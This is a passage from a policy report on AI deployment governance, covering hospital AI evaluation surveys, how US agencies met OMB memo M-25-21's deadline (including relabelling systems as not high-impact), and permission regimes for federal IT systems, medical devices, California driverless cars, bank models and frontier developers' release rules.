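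Public commitments are rarer. The Thomson Reuters Foundation's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026) draws on what companies disclose. According to a summary by the library Altiorem, only 13% of 2,972 companies in 11 sectors aligned their AI strategy with a formal framework. Some companies may follow a framework without disclosing it, and others may announce one and ignore it. The 13% also covers formal frameworks in general, so it is not an adoption rate for NIST's. Figures for NIST's framework alone circulate widely, but many have no traceable source.

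The impact assessments that companies disclose often address a narrower question than whether to deploy. Among companies that reported an impact assessment, the most common types concerned data protection (18%) and privacy (14%), according to Thomson Reuters. The hospital would learn from a privacy assessment whether the vendor may see patients' records, but not how many sepsis cases the alert would miss.

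The most detailed figures come from US hospitals. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, used a 2024 survey to which about half of the hospitals contacted responded. The 1,587 hospitals that used predictive AI, which includes sepsis alerts, reported how many of their models they evaluated:

| Type of evaluation | All or most models | Some or few models | Don't know |
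|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 11% | 15% |
| Bias | 57% | 17% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 58% | 20% | 18% |

Practice seems to be improving. In 2023, only 63% of hospitals evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy, and 44% evaluated for bias. Hardly any hospital said it did no evaluation, but many did not know whether they did. The respondent was typically the hospital's chief information officer, and one who did not know whether anyone had checked the models for bias probably could not have blocked a launch over it.

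Two-thirds of the hospitals also had a committee or task force responsible for evaluating predictive AI, and 55% gave the responsibility to a designated senior executive. Three-quarters named more than one responsible party, and a quarter named four. Chang and colleagues compare this to banking, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors each check a model. Sharing responsibility could work well in a hospital if one of the four parties can refuse a model, but each might also assume that another will do so. A party responsible for evaluation may not have the power to veto a model, and these figures do not show how many models hospitals rejected or switched off.

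Generative AI may have made the evaluators' job harder since then. Richwine and colleagues found that 77% of hospitals used it in 2025, and cite an earlier estimate of 32% for 2024. They expect the speed of adoption to make effective governance harder. Their survey results cover what hospitals use and who developed it, but not how carefully anyone tested it.

BCG's *Trust Imperative 5.0* (2026), a consultancy's report on ten countries, found many government organisations similarly unsure what evidence is sufficient, who owns the deployment decision and what "safe enough" means. These questions are close to the first three elements of a binding deployment decision.

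### What happens inside organisations

A survey respondent can report that a template exists without knowing how staff use it. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) observed this directly at a technology organisation in 2023, spending about 22 hours in governance meetings, project meetings and working sessions. They also interviewed staff. The organisation's committed governance team wrote templates, trained people and coached them individually.

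Data scientists mostly ignored the templates. One filled in the parts about data sources, which she needed for her own task, and skipped the sections on fairness and validation. One team completed its templates afterwards, solely to show clients that it had complied. When asked about possible concerns, one data scientist immediately said the project had none. Such concerns came up only once, in passing, in the project meetings that the governance team attended.

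Templates completed after the fact could look good to an auditor or a client, so it is worth checking when staff wrote a document as well as what it contains. Nahar and colleagues warn against generalising from one organisation, but one developer told them she would use the templates only if they were mandatory. A required check in the release pipeline is one way to make them mandatory, though it would not make her think harder about the answers.

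The researchers tried to solve that second problem with short, surprising stories about harm that a participant's own system might cause. In a trial with 29 practitioners, those who read these stories spent about ten times as long identifying harms as those who read ordinary ones, and they identified more kinds. The trial did not measure whether participants later changed or cancelled a product.

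In *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, Simons and Broniatowski (2026) used simulated staff to examine what happens after staff identify a risk. They gave an AI model the NIST framework and asked it to answer as one of four people at a lender, from a senior executive down to the owner of an AI system. The simulated lender used either a conventional model that scored loan applicants or a language model that helped staff decide on loans. The problems included staff relying too much on the AI and a possible disparity between groups of borrowers.

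An AI scorer then judged that all 120 answers showed an understanding of the role and turned NIST's language into suitable local tasks. Only 57 produced what the researchers call governance value, broadly meaning that the work reached someone who could act on it and a decision or correction came back. Just 22 also described a plausible way to reduce risk.

All 30 answers from senior executives produced governance value, but only three of the 30 from system owners did. This is partly a result of the design, because the scoring rewarded a connection to authority and executives start out with more of it. The difference between the two kinds of AI is more informative. The conventional model had scores and thresholds that staff could adjust, and 17 of the 60 answers about it plausibly reduced risk, compared with five of the 60 about the language model. None of the 20 answers about overreliance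 on the language model plausibly reduced risk. The simulated staff could see that colleagues depended on it too much, but they had no obvious setting to change.

These results can suggest where a real lender might run into trouble, but they cannot show how often it happens.

### Does adopting a framework reduce harm?

None of these surveys and studies shows that adopting a framework reduces harm, because none compares harm to patients or borrowers at organisations that adopted one with harm at organisations that did not. They count policies, committees and evaluations, observe how staff use templates, or score simulated answers. Chang and colleagues mention the NIST framework but treat its contribution to effective evaluation and monitoring as an open question.

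Comparing hospitals that evaluate their models with hospitals that don't could also mislead. In the same survey, larger hospitals and those belonging to a hospital system were more likely to evaluate their models for accuracy and bias. If their patients did better, the cause might be the evaluations, or more staff and newer equipment. A more convincing study would follow the same hospitals before and after they gave someone the power to refuse a system, and would count missed cases of sepsis as well as completed assessments.

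## What happened when US agencies had to comply or stop using AI?

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies run, gave US civilian agencies until 3 April 2026 to put minimum safeguards in place for AI that could seriously affect people, or stop using it. This left them less choice than a hospital or bank, which can usually decide whether to give anyone the power to stop an AI system. Agencies completed a lot of missing documentation, withdrew a few systems, and relabelled some others as lower-risk, which exempted those systems from the safeguards. The order set no minimum level of performance, so an agency could document a poor result and keep using the system.

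### Which systems fall under the order

The order to comply or stop using AI is OMB memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). It covers AI that executive agencies develop, buy or use, except in national security systems, and its safeguards do not bind the intelligence agencies. The safeguards apply only to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, for example, people's rights, health, safety or access to services.

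The phrase "a principal basis" allows a decision to have more than one. If a loan officer gives equal weight to an AI fraud score and the applicant's own documents, the score is arguably a principal basis even though the officer makes the decision. OMB also states that AI can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision.

The memo lists 15 categories of use that OMB presumes to be high-impact. They include diagnosing patients or assessing their risks, facial recognition in law enforcement, detecting fraud against government services, and hiring federal staff. If a Veterans Affairs hospital bought the sepsis alert described earlier, the alert would fall under the first of these. However, the list covers only AI that "serves as a principal basis" for an agency's decision or action. On a strict reading, an official must decide whether the AI meets that test before the presumption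 applies, even though the presumption should help the official decide this.

An official who decides that a use in one of these categories is not high-impact must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, who can reverse the decision at any time. The agency must also publish a summary of its reasons. OMB does not have to approve the decision.

The requirement to comply or stop using AI came largely from M-24-10, a memo that the Biden administration issued in March 2024. Before deploying AI in either of the memo's two categories, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting", agencies had to carry out impact assessments, real-world testing and independent evaluation, according to New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory*. From December 2024 they had to stop using any such system they could not bring into compliance, as the law and policy site Just Security explains.

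Sources differ on how much the definition changed. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) contrasts the new test with a broader one from 2024, which covered AI that could "control or significantly influence" outcomes. But *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’*, from the government technology news site FedScoop, describes the two definitions as similar, with both centred on "a principal basis". They are probably referring to different parts of the 2024 memo.

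### What an agency has to complete

OMB requires seven practices for high-impact AI. This is roughly what they would mean for the sepsis alert.

| Practice | What the Veterans Affairs hospital would do |
|---|---|
| Pre-deployment testing | Test the alert in a way that reflects real use, and plan how to reduce its risks |
| Impact assessment | Describe the alert's purpose, benefits, data, costs and effects on patients, then get a review and a signature |
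| Monitoring | Watch for changes in the alert, its data or the way staff use it |
| Training | Teach nurses how to interpret the warnings and act on them |
| Human oversight | Make people accountable for the alert and, where practicable, give it a fail-safe |
| Appeals | Offer patients a timely human review of harmful decisions, when appropriate |
| Feedback | Let staff and the public comment, and use what they say |

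An agency that cannot inspect a vendor's model still has to test it. OMB suggests sending queries to the product and studying the answers, or giving the vendor test data and getting the results.

The impact assessment is the most demanding of the seven. Unlike the EU's fundamental rights assessment, it must compare the expected benefit with the agency's existing process. Hospital B, whose specialist nurses miss four cases of sepsis a year, would have to record that it expected to miss five with the alert. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system then reviews the assessment for concerns and gaps. The reviewer's comments go to the official who will accept the risk and sign.

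But the reviewer cannot block the system. OMB wants officials at the "lowest appropriate level" to accept risks, and encourages agencies to choose people who are accountable for the outcome of the work. Those people understand the task best, but they may also be the ones who asked for the system. The chief AI officer has a similar conflict, because OMB has the same person promote AI and oversee compliance. Risk acceptance is also separate from a system's authorization to operate.

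One of the two exceptions is for pilots, which do not have to follow the seven practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. The agency should still apply the practices where practicable and let people opt in and out where possible. OMB does not say how many people or months count as limited.

The other exception is a waiver. A chief AI officer can waive one or more practices for a particular system after finding in writing that following them would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably obstruct critical operations.

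### Whether a bad result can end a deployment

Whether an agency must stop using an AI depends mainly on paperwork. If a high-impact use does not comply with the minimum practices, the agency must "safely discontinue" the AI. Suppose Hospitals A and B both belonged to Veterans Affairs and were already using the alert on 3 April 2026. Hospital B has completed all seven practices, and its file shows that patients are slightly worse off than they were under the specialist nurses. An official has read and signed the file, so Hospital B does not have to discontinue the alert.

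Hospital A's AI alert has cut missed cases from 40 a year to five, but nobody has finished the independent review. Without a waiver, the hospital must switch the alert off and would miss about 35 more cases a year until the review was done. A waiver makes sense here because the chief AI officer could find that switching the alert off during the review would put patients at greater risk.

Two sentences in the memo's overview go further. Agencies must have a plan to discontinue high-impact AI that is "not performing at an appropriate level", and they must cease using AI if "proper risk mitigation is not possible". A doctor at Hospital B could cite both against the alert. But OMB does not define "appropriate" or "proper", and leaves the agency to judge. Under the first of these sentences, the suspension also lasts only until the agency complies with the memo, which again depends on the seven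 practices.

No test result ends a deployment unless somebody at the agency decides that it is bad enough, and the memo does not require the agency to set that threshold beforehand. An agency could set one itself, since OMB encourages agencies to develop their own practices. In a 2026 report on the related subject of AI and privacy, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, recommended that OMB provide more guidance on evaluating and auditing models and on setting performance metrics, according to ExecutiveGov.

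### What agencies did at the deadline

Brookings found that more than 85% of the deployed high-impact AI uses in agencies' 2025 inventories lacked some required information about safeguards. Most agencies began publishing these inventories in January 2026.

In April, reporters asked 28 agencies how they had complied. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* compares the answers with the agencies' public inventories.

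| Agency | What it reported or changed |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses; retired four deployed uses or moved them back to pre-deployment |
| Labor | Listed one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal details from text; said it had paused or ended any use that fell short |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but listed the independent review as incomplete |
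| State | Retired one high-impact pilot; gave no information about appeals for its other two high-impact uses |
| Energy | Relabelled its two deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabelled a records management system; its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement |
| General Services Administration | Said it had not had to end any use; published an inventory without risk levels |
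| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | Did not respond or publish an update |

Veterans Affairs is the best evidence that the deadline worked. It had by far the most to document, including systems that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams, and it withdrew four others from use. The order was meant to bring about such withdrawals, and a system in pre-deployment can return to use once the work is complete. FedScoop does not give the reasons for the withdrawals, so they may have had nothing to do with test results.

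A completed field is also weak evidence that a test was good. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who contributed to the Biden administration's AI policies, said the department's previous inventory had explained more about how it protected veterans. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, she acknowledged that the department might be taking the same care but publishing less about it.

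NASA's answer shows why it helps to check an agency's statement against its inventory. An agency must complete the impact assessment, including the independent review, before deployment. If NASA was already using the system, it should have stopped because of the unfinished review alone.

Agencies that missed the deadline faced few direct consequences. OMB can demand reports and hold periodic reviews, but the memo sets no penalty and states that it creates no rights for the public. At the deadline, Homeland Security was using a high-impact app called Mobile Fortify, which agents use to photograph people and check their identity against a database. The department had published no evidence by then that it had the required safeguards. A partial government shutdown had limited its work for more than 50 days, but the department had known about the deadline for a year.

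### What the later inventories and audits found

Homeland Security updated its inventory in July, more than three months late. It had generally filled in the safeguards for its more than 50 high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*. It had also retired three of them. One was Hurricane Score, which Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had used since 2019 to rate how likely people with pending immigration cases were to abscond. Another screened job applicants' résumés.

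Retiring Hurricane Score may have been the most consequential withdrawal after the order, because the agency had used it for seven years and it could have affected how the agency treated people. The inventory gives no reason for the decision. Valerie Wirtschafter, a researcher at Brookings, guessed that the tool had not helped as the agency intended.

Other changes in the update are harder to defend. ICE moved a licence plate reader back to the pilot stage and deleted its description of the safeguards, although the tool had been in use since September 2025. Pilots can run without the full safeguards, so this change could have allowed ICE to keep using the tool without them. ICE did not say whether it had also reduced the tool's use. The updated inventory also showed that a translation tool for immigration interviews had been in use since June 2025, although the previous version had listed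 it as not yet deployed. *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) concludes that the department and ICE had not met even the administration's minimal transparency standards.

The Small Business Administration (SBA) had not publicly reported any high-impact uses of AI. In September 2026 its inspector general found that the agency had no process for identifying them, as FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports. The agency was also paying the software company Palantir $300,000 for a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans, but its AI inventory did not list the pilot. The model could flag a loan as fraudulent, and the inspector general disagreed with managers who argued that the pilot was not high-impact.

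The inspector general has the better argument, since detecting fraud against government services is on OMB's list and a fraud flag could lead to an investigation. Calling the project a pilot would not have been enough either, because a pilot still needs the chief AI officer's certification. The agency accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations.

The SBA had disclosure problems before this. It published no AI inventories from 2021 to 2024, according to the GAO findings reported in MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*.

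### Why relabelling is easier than a waiver

OMB's combined inventory for 2025, published on 14 April 2026, listed 3,611 AI uses, and agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of them, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Brookings counted 445 high-impact uses. FedScoop reports that agencies had presumed another 110 uses to be high-impact and then determined that they were not.

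Waivers were much rarer. At the deadline, FedScoop described only one in use, for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons from past work. The Energy Department had waived the tool's independent review, but it had also classed the tool as not high-impact, so no waiver was needed.

The rules make this pattern fairly predictable. Only the chief AI officer can grant a waiver, and the officer has to assess the specific system, report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and certify it again every year. That waiver may excuse the agency from only one practice. The agency avoids all seven practices if a lower official writes a note explaining that the AI is not a principal basis for any decision and the chief AI officer does not object.

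Homeland Security has since given its chief AI officer a broader waiver power than OMB's memo does. The memo lets a chief AI officer waive only the safeguards for high-impact AI. The department's new directive lets the officer waive any requirement in the directive, including the bans on certain uses, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026).

### Correction or evasion?

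Some of the relabelling was probably right. The Energy Department, for example, relabelled Copilot for Microsoft 365, a general office assistant. If staff use it to draft emails and summarise meetings, its output is not a principal basis for decisions about anyone's rights. A good classification process should remove such labels, because writing impact assessments for office software leaves staff less time for the systems that could hurt people.

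Brookings matched more than 1,000 AI uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that agencies had flagged as rights- or safety-impacting, 175 kept an equivalent label and 32 lost it, so agencies do not seem to have removed the label wholesale. Eight other uses gained one for the first time. But nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, including tools for sorting threats at FBI field offices. The order in which agents look at threats could well affect whom they investigate. The comparison also leaves out uses that agencies added in 2025 and most of the changes they made around the deadline.

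The share of AI uses that agencies label high-impact also varies more than the differences in their work seem to justify. It was 59% at Veterans Affairs and 36% at Justice, but FedScoop found that the Department of Health and Human Services listed only two among nearly 450. One of the department's tools, formerly classified as safety-impacting, shows how hard it is to judge such changes in classification from outside.

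In 2024, the department described a tool that would sort reports about the safety of children released from its care and recommend which ones staff should read first. A similar entry in the 2025 inventory lists only extracting information and checking that the forms are complete. The published entry does not show whether the department removed the ranking or changed only the description. The lower label is correct only if it removed the ranking, because the tool would then no longer influence which child gets help first.

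Homeland Security's July update mixes good and bad practice. The department explained that officers use one visa database for advanced searches and do not base decisions on its output. It also moved a Transportation Security Administration screening tool up to high-impact. But Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason, and deleted its earlier description of the tool's safeguards. Unless the agency published its reasons elsewhere, this falls short of OMB's requirement to explain such decisions publicly. The deletion also leaves outsiders unable to compare the old safeguards with any that remain.

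It is therefore reasonable to suspect evasion in particular cases, especially in immigration and law enforcement, but the evidence does not show that evasion was the general pattern. Better disclosure would help to identify the cases where it occurred. Inventory entries are typically a sentence long, according to Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*. An agency could instead publish how often staff reach a different conclusion from the AI. If reviewers at a benefits office overturned only two of its 1,000 fraud flags, the office would need a good explanation of why the flags were not a principal basis for its decisions. Even if the flags were nearly always right, the tool would still be the main basis for the decisions and should have the safeguards.

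Friedler told FedScoop that a simpler test would be whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. Officials would find this easier to apply and harder to avoid. It would also cover many more systems, perhaps including the search tool for visa records, so agencies that struggled to document 445 high-impact uses would have more to document.

### Hiring, and what counts as human review

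In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, told other agencies how it interprets "a principal basis". OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses includes hiring and pre-employment screening. But OPM advised that AI for writing job announcements, evaluating applicants, checking files before an offer and analysing hiring data is generally not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026).

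OPM's argument applies only when an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the AI's work. In OPM's view, the official's own review then justifies the decision, so the AI's output is no longer a principal basis for it. OPM wrote the memo partly because it thought some agencies had become overly cautious.

This seems right for job announcements, but much less so for evaluating applicants. Suppose 800 people apply for a post, and the AI summarises their applications and recommends 40. An official reads those 40 closely and chooses someone. The official has independently reviewed the successful candidate, but the other 760 were rejected mainly because the AI didn't recommend them. To meet OPM's condition for everyone, the official would have to review all 800 applications, which would use up much of the time the AI was supposed to save. Quinn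 Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clearer instructions but found this part of the memo the most worrying.

Homeland Security relies on a related argument for ELITE, a Palantir tool. FedScoop reports that the department describes the tool's outputs as only "normalized address data" and says they are not a principal basis for decisions. But according to Froude's *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (2026), ICE agents use ELITE to map potential deportation targets in an area. Even a simple output like an address can determine which street agents visit. Froude considers it a fallacy to treat human review as proof that a tool is low-risk.

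Human review also takes staff, which some agencies have been losing. In October 2026 an IT official at the Agriculture Department called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). An agency in that position cannot use OPM's argument to avoid the high-impact label, because the argument depends on an official having time to check the AI's work.

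## Where does permission to operate already depend on evidence?

OMB's order let agencies keep using an AI system after a poor test result, but they may not run any information system, with or without AI, until a named official has authorised it. Permission also depends on evidence, to varying degrees, for medical devices, driverless cars, bank models and the most capable general-purpose AI. California's driverless-car permits come closest to having all five elements of a binding deployment decision. In November 2026 the state used them to bar the robotaxi company Waymo from freeways while its city service continued.

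### Federal information systems

Butler and Douglas explain in *Authorization to Operate Field Guide* that an authorization to operate is a senior official's decision to let a system run on an agency's behalf and explicitly accept the risk. The process comes from NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), usually called SP 800-37. Despite the similar title, this document is separate from NIST's AI framework and covers only security and privacy.

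Suppose a Veterans Affairs hospital wants to run the sepsis alert. Staff first rate how much damage a security failure could do. They then choose a matching set of safeguards, which NIST calls controls, from its catalogue. For a system of moderate impact, the starting set has nearly 300. An assessor checks whether the controls work, and staff write a plan for fixing the ones that don't. The authorising official reads all this and has four options:

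- grant an authorization to operate, with conditions if necessary;
- grant an authorization to use, which, as Rise8, a software company, explains, means accepting another organisation's existing file on a system;
- authorise shared controls, such as a data centre's locks and backup power, that several systems rely on;
- deny authorization, which also stops a system that is already running.

The official must be a government employee. Assistants can prepare everything except the decision itself.

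Agencies have traditionally authorized systems for a fixed period, often three years. Under the newer approach, ongoing authorization, an official instead reviews monitoring results at a fixed frequency. According to the NIST text in Rise8's *Ongoing Authorization*, an official who finds the risk no longer acceptable can require further measures or issue "a full denial of the authorization". Permission to keep operating then depends on recent evidence, although a monthly review could become a formality if the official never expects to refuse.

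The weakest element is the criterion for granting permission. The hospital chooses its controls before the assessor tests them, but NIST leaves the official to judge, after seeing the results, how many failures are tolerable. An official could accept 40 open weaknesses in one system and refuse another with ten, which may be right if the 40 are trivial.

The scope is also narrow. An inaccurate alert could pass, while an accurate one could fail because the vendor leaves patient records unencrypted. The file would not normally include the five missed cases a year.

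NIST plans to bring more of AI's risks into this process. In an August 2025 concept paper, it proposed control overlays, which adapt its catalogue to particular uses. It suggested overlays for generative AI assistants, predictive models, single AI agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. An overlay for predictive models might require the hospital to protect the alert's training data from tampering and restrict who can change the model. The assessor would check those controls along with the others, and the official could refuse authorization if they were inadequate.

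Adding evidence to an existing approval process takes much less work than setting up a new one. But the overlays are about security. They would help if an attacker corrupted the data so that the alert missed more cases, but would do little if the alert were bad at recognising sepsis in cancer patients. To cover this, an authorising official could make performance a condition of the authorisation, for example by requiring that the alert lead to no more than six missed cases a year.

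The main drawback of the process is paperwork. An authorization to use saves some of it by letting one organisation rely on another's file, but that file describes the system as the other organisation ran it. Private organisations may adopt the process voluntarily, according to NIST's *Special Publication 800-37, Revision 2*. A private hospital would probably do better to copy the requirements for a named official and an end date than to copy all the controls.

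### Medical devices

A vendor that wants to sell the sepsis alert in the United States may need marketing authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates some software as a medical device. A 2016 statute exempts certain software that supports clinicians' decisions if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently check the basis for each recommendation. An alert is therefore more likely to need authorization if it depends on a model that clinicians cannot check.

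There are three main routes:

| Route | Typical device | What the maker has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Similar to one already on the market | The device is "substantially equivalent" to the older one |
| De Novo | A new kind, with low or moderate risk | With suitable safeguards, there is reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective |
| Premarket approval | High-risk | Scientific evidence, usually from clinical trials, gives reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective |

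Most AI devices have taken the 510(k) route. In April 2024 the FDA used the De Novo route for Sepsis ImmunoScore, a tool from Prenosis that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis. Makers of later sepsis tools can seek 510(k) clearance by comparing their products with it.

The FDA reviews a product for a stated intended use, so the maker cannot decide what the product is for after testing it. In draft guidance from January 2025, the agency recommended that makers of AI devices test them on data not used for training, ideally from several sites, and report results for different patient groups. A hospital could rarely afford to gather this much evidence itself.

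However, to show substantial equivalence, a manufacturer compares its device with another product, not with a hospital's present care. If the older device catches 85% of sepsis cases and the new alert catches 86%, the FDA might well clear the alert, even though Hospital B's specialist nurses already catch 98%. Mediocre devices can also be cleared because the first device they were compared with was mediocre.

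The hospital still has to decide whether to buy the alert, which wards to use it in, who responds to the warnings and whether nurses can stop their hourly checks. It also has to find out whether the vendor's results hold for its own patients. Federal law lets clinicians use a legally marketed device in ways the FDA has not reviewed, so a doctor could use an alert intended for adults on a 15-year-old.

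FDA authorization of a medical device normally has no end date, and the manufacturer can get some later changes approved in advance. Manufacturers and hospitals have to report deaths that a device may have caused, and the FDA can order a recall or withdraw approval. This system works better for an infusion pump that visibly breaks than for software that fails to issue an alert, because when a patient dies of sepsis, staff may not think to ask whether the software should have warned them.

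The FDA aims to decide on a 510(k) application within 90 days and a De Novo request within 150, not counting the time the applicant takes to answer questions. The vendor also has to pay for the studies. A company with hundreds of hospital customers can spread that cost among them, but one with three may give up.

### Driverless cars in California

In California, a company needs a deployment permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) before it can run driverless cars on public roads outside a testing programme. The DMV approved its current rules on 28 April 2026. A company must first test its cars with a safety driver and then without one, completing 50,000 miles at each stage for ordinary vehicles, according to *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026). That distance, roughly what four American drivers cover in a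 year, is enough to expose common faults but not to measure how often the cars have rare, fatal crashes.

The company also has to submit a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is safe. Under the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, which contains the text of the rules, the safety case must cover technical failures, AI, cybersecurity and daily operations. The company also submits its collision reports from the past year, along with records of certain braking events and of cars that got stuck. It signs its plans and reports under penalty of perjury, and the DMV can ask outside experts to review the safety case.

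The DMV must approve a complete application if the company's testing convinces the department that the system "does not pose an unreasonable risk" of accident, death or injury. Otherwise it can refuse, and the company has 60 days to request a hearing. The rules do not set a maximum crash rate, so this criterion leaves much more to judgement than Hospital A's limit of six missed cases. The evidence comes largely from the applicant, which must certify that it is satisfied its cars are safe.

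In October 2023 the DMV suspended the permits of Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. The department said that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The current rules allow immediate suspension for misrepresentation, but this depends on the DMV discovering it.

A permit covers only particular operating conditions, such as types of road, areas, hours and speeds. The company must certify that its cars cannot drive themselves outside the conditions for which it designed them. To add a type of road or an area, it has to apply again, normally after another 25,000 test miles, and wait for approval. Emergency officials can also close an area temporarily, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it. These barriers to unapproved use are stronger than those in any of the other regimes because they are partly built into the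 product.

A software barrier still depends on the car recognising its surroundings. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars drove into active construction zones on 18 May 2026, and that restrictions and corrective measures followed. Waymo paused its freeway rides and in June filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen such incursions. It resumed the rides later in the year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

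On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. On 11 November, California's DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard" and barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the DMV announced the order on 17 November.

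The DMV normally has to give 30 days' notice before it restricts a permit, but it can act immediately against an imminent hazard. A company can get a hearing within 21 days of requesting one, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime. The restriction on Waymo will last until the company shows that it has fixed the problem. Waymo also stopped its freeway rides in other states, where the DMV has no authority.

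The DMV acted quickly and kept its order narrow, leaving Waymo free to keep driving on city streets. Waymo cites figures showing that its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but a low average crash rate does not rule out a particular danger to road workers.

The order may also put some former passengers at higher risk in ordinary cars, if Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on the rest of the freeway. The rules do not require the DMV to compare these risks before it acts on a hazard. Whatever evidence supported Waymo's return to the freeways after May did not prevent the incidents in November. The DMV lifts a restriction when it is satisfied with the company's data, so it could make the same mistake again.

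Permits also take time, partly because a second regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (2026), has to approve passenger service. On 28 January 2026, Waymo asked it for permission to serve more of the state and use a new vehicle, and received approval on 14 August, 198 days later. According to a California State Assembly paper, 36 companies have permits to test with a driver, six have permits to test without one, and Waymo is the only autonomous vehicle company with a deployment permit. That may be because the rules are demanding or because the technology is hard to build.

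### Bank models

A US bank does not need a permit for its credit-scoring model, but regulators have published guidance on how banks should check their models. For 15 years the main guidance was the Federal Reserve's SR 11-7 (2011), which NIST's Playbook cites. It relied on "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed people who can get a model changed. OCC's *Bulletin 2011-12* (2011), from the regulator of national banks, explains that effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. For example, reviewers have the wrong incentive if their bonus depends on the launch, and no influence if senior managers ignore them.

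SR 11-7 came fairly close to a rule for refusing a model. In it, the Federal Reserve told banks to keep a model with significant deficiencies out of use, or use it only under tight constraints, until they had fixed the problems. If the problems were too severe to fix, they should reject the model. The Federal Reserve also wanted the staff who control model risk to have authority to restrict a model's use.

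On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced this guidance with SR 26-2, announced in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps effective challenge. The regulators still expect validation before first use in most cases, but accept that a bank may have an urgent business need to start using a model earlier. The bank should then consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

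The regulators no longer advise banks to reject a bad model or tell them when to stop using one. When results fall outside a bank's own performance thresholds, the regulators now say that "model adjustment, recalibration, or redevelopment may be warranted". The bank can still decide to stop using the model.

The new guidance also has less force. SR 11-7 was not law either, but examiners often relied on it when they criticised a bank's models. The regulators now state that failing to follow the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism". They can still act if poor management of models leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. If a bank launched a credit-scoring model that nobody had validated, for example, an examiner would have to show that this was unsafe or unlawful.

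SR 26-2 is also narrower in scope. The regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they exclude generative AI and AI agents. It covers a conventional credit-scoring model but not a chatbot that answers customers who cannot repay their loans. The regulators plan a separate request for information on AI models, according to *OCC, Fed, and FDIC Just Replaced SR 11-7* (Leung, 2026).

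A smaller change is in the definition of model risk. In 2011 the Federal Reserve asked banks to consider the "possible adverse consequences (including financial loss)" of decisions based on models. Model risk now means the potential for "adverse financial consequences". Reviewers may therefore pay less attention to reliable borrowers whom the model rejects, although fair-lending law still protects some of them.

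The regulators had a reasonable case for loosening the guidance. Validating every model to a high standard is expensive, and a team that spends two months on a model for forecasting branch visits has less time for the one that decides mortgage applications. But the regulators could have reduced that burden by exempting minor models while keeping the advice to reject bad models.

Under both versions, banks should validate vendors' models as well as their own, even when the vendor withholds the code. They can do this partly by comparing the model's predictions with what later happened. The same practice would be useful to any organisation that buys AI.

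### Frontier developers' own rules

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, have written their own rules for when to release them. In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability, for instance in cybersecurity, until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A model that reaches the "Critical" level also requires safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

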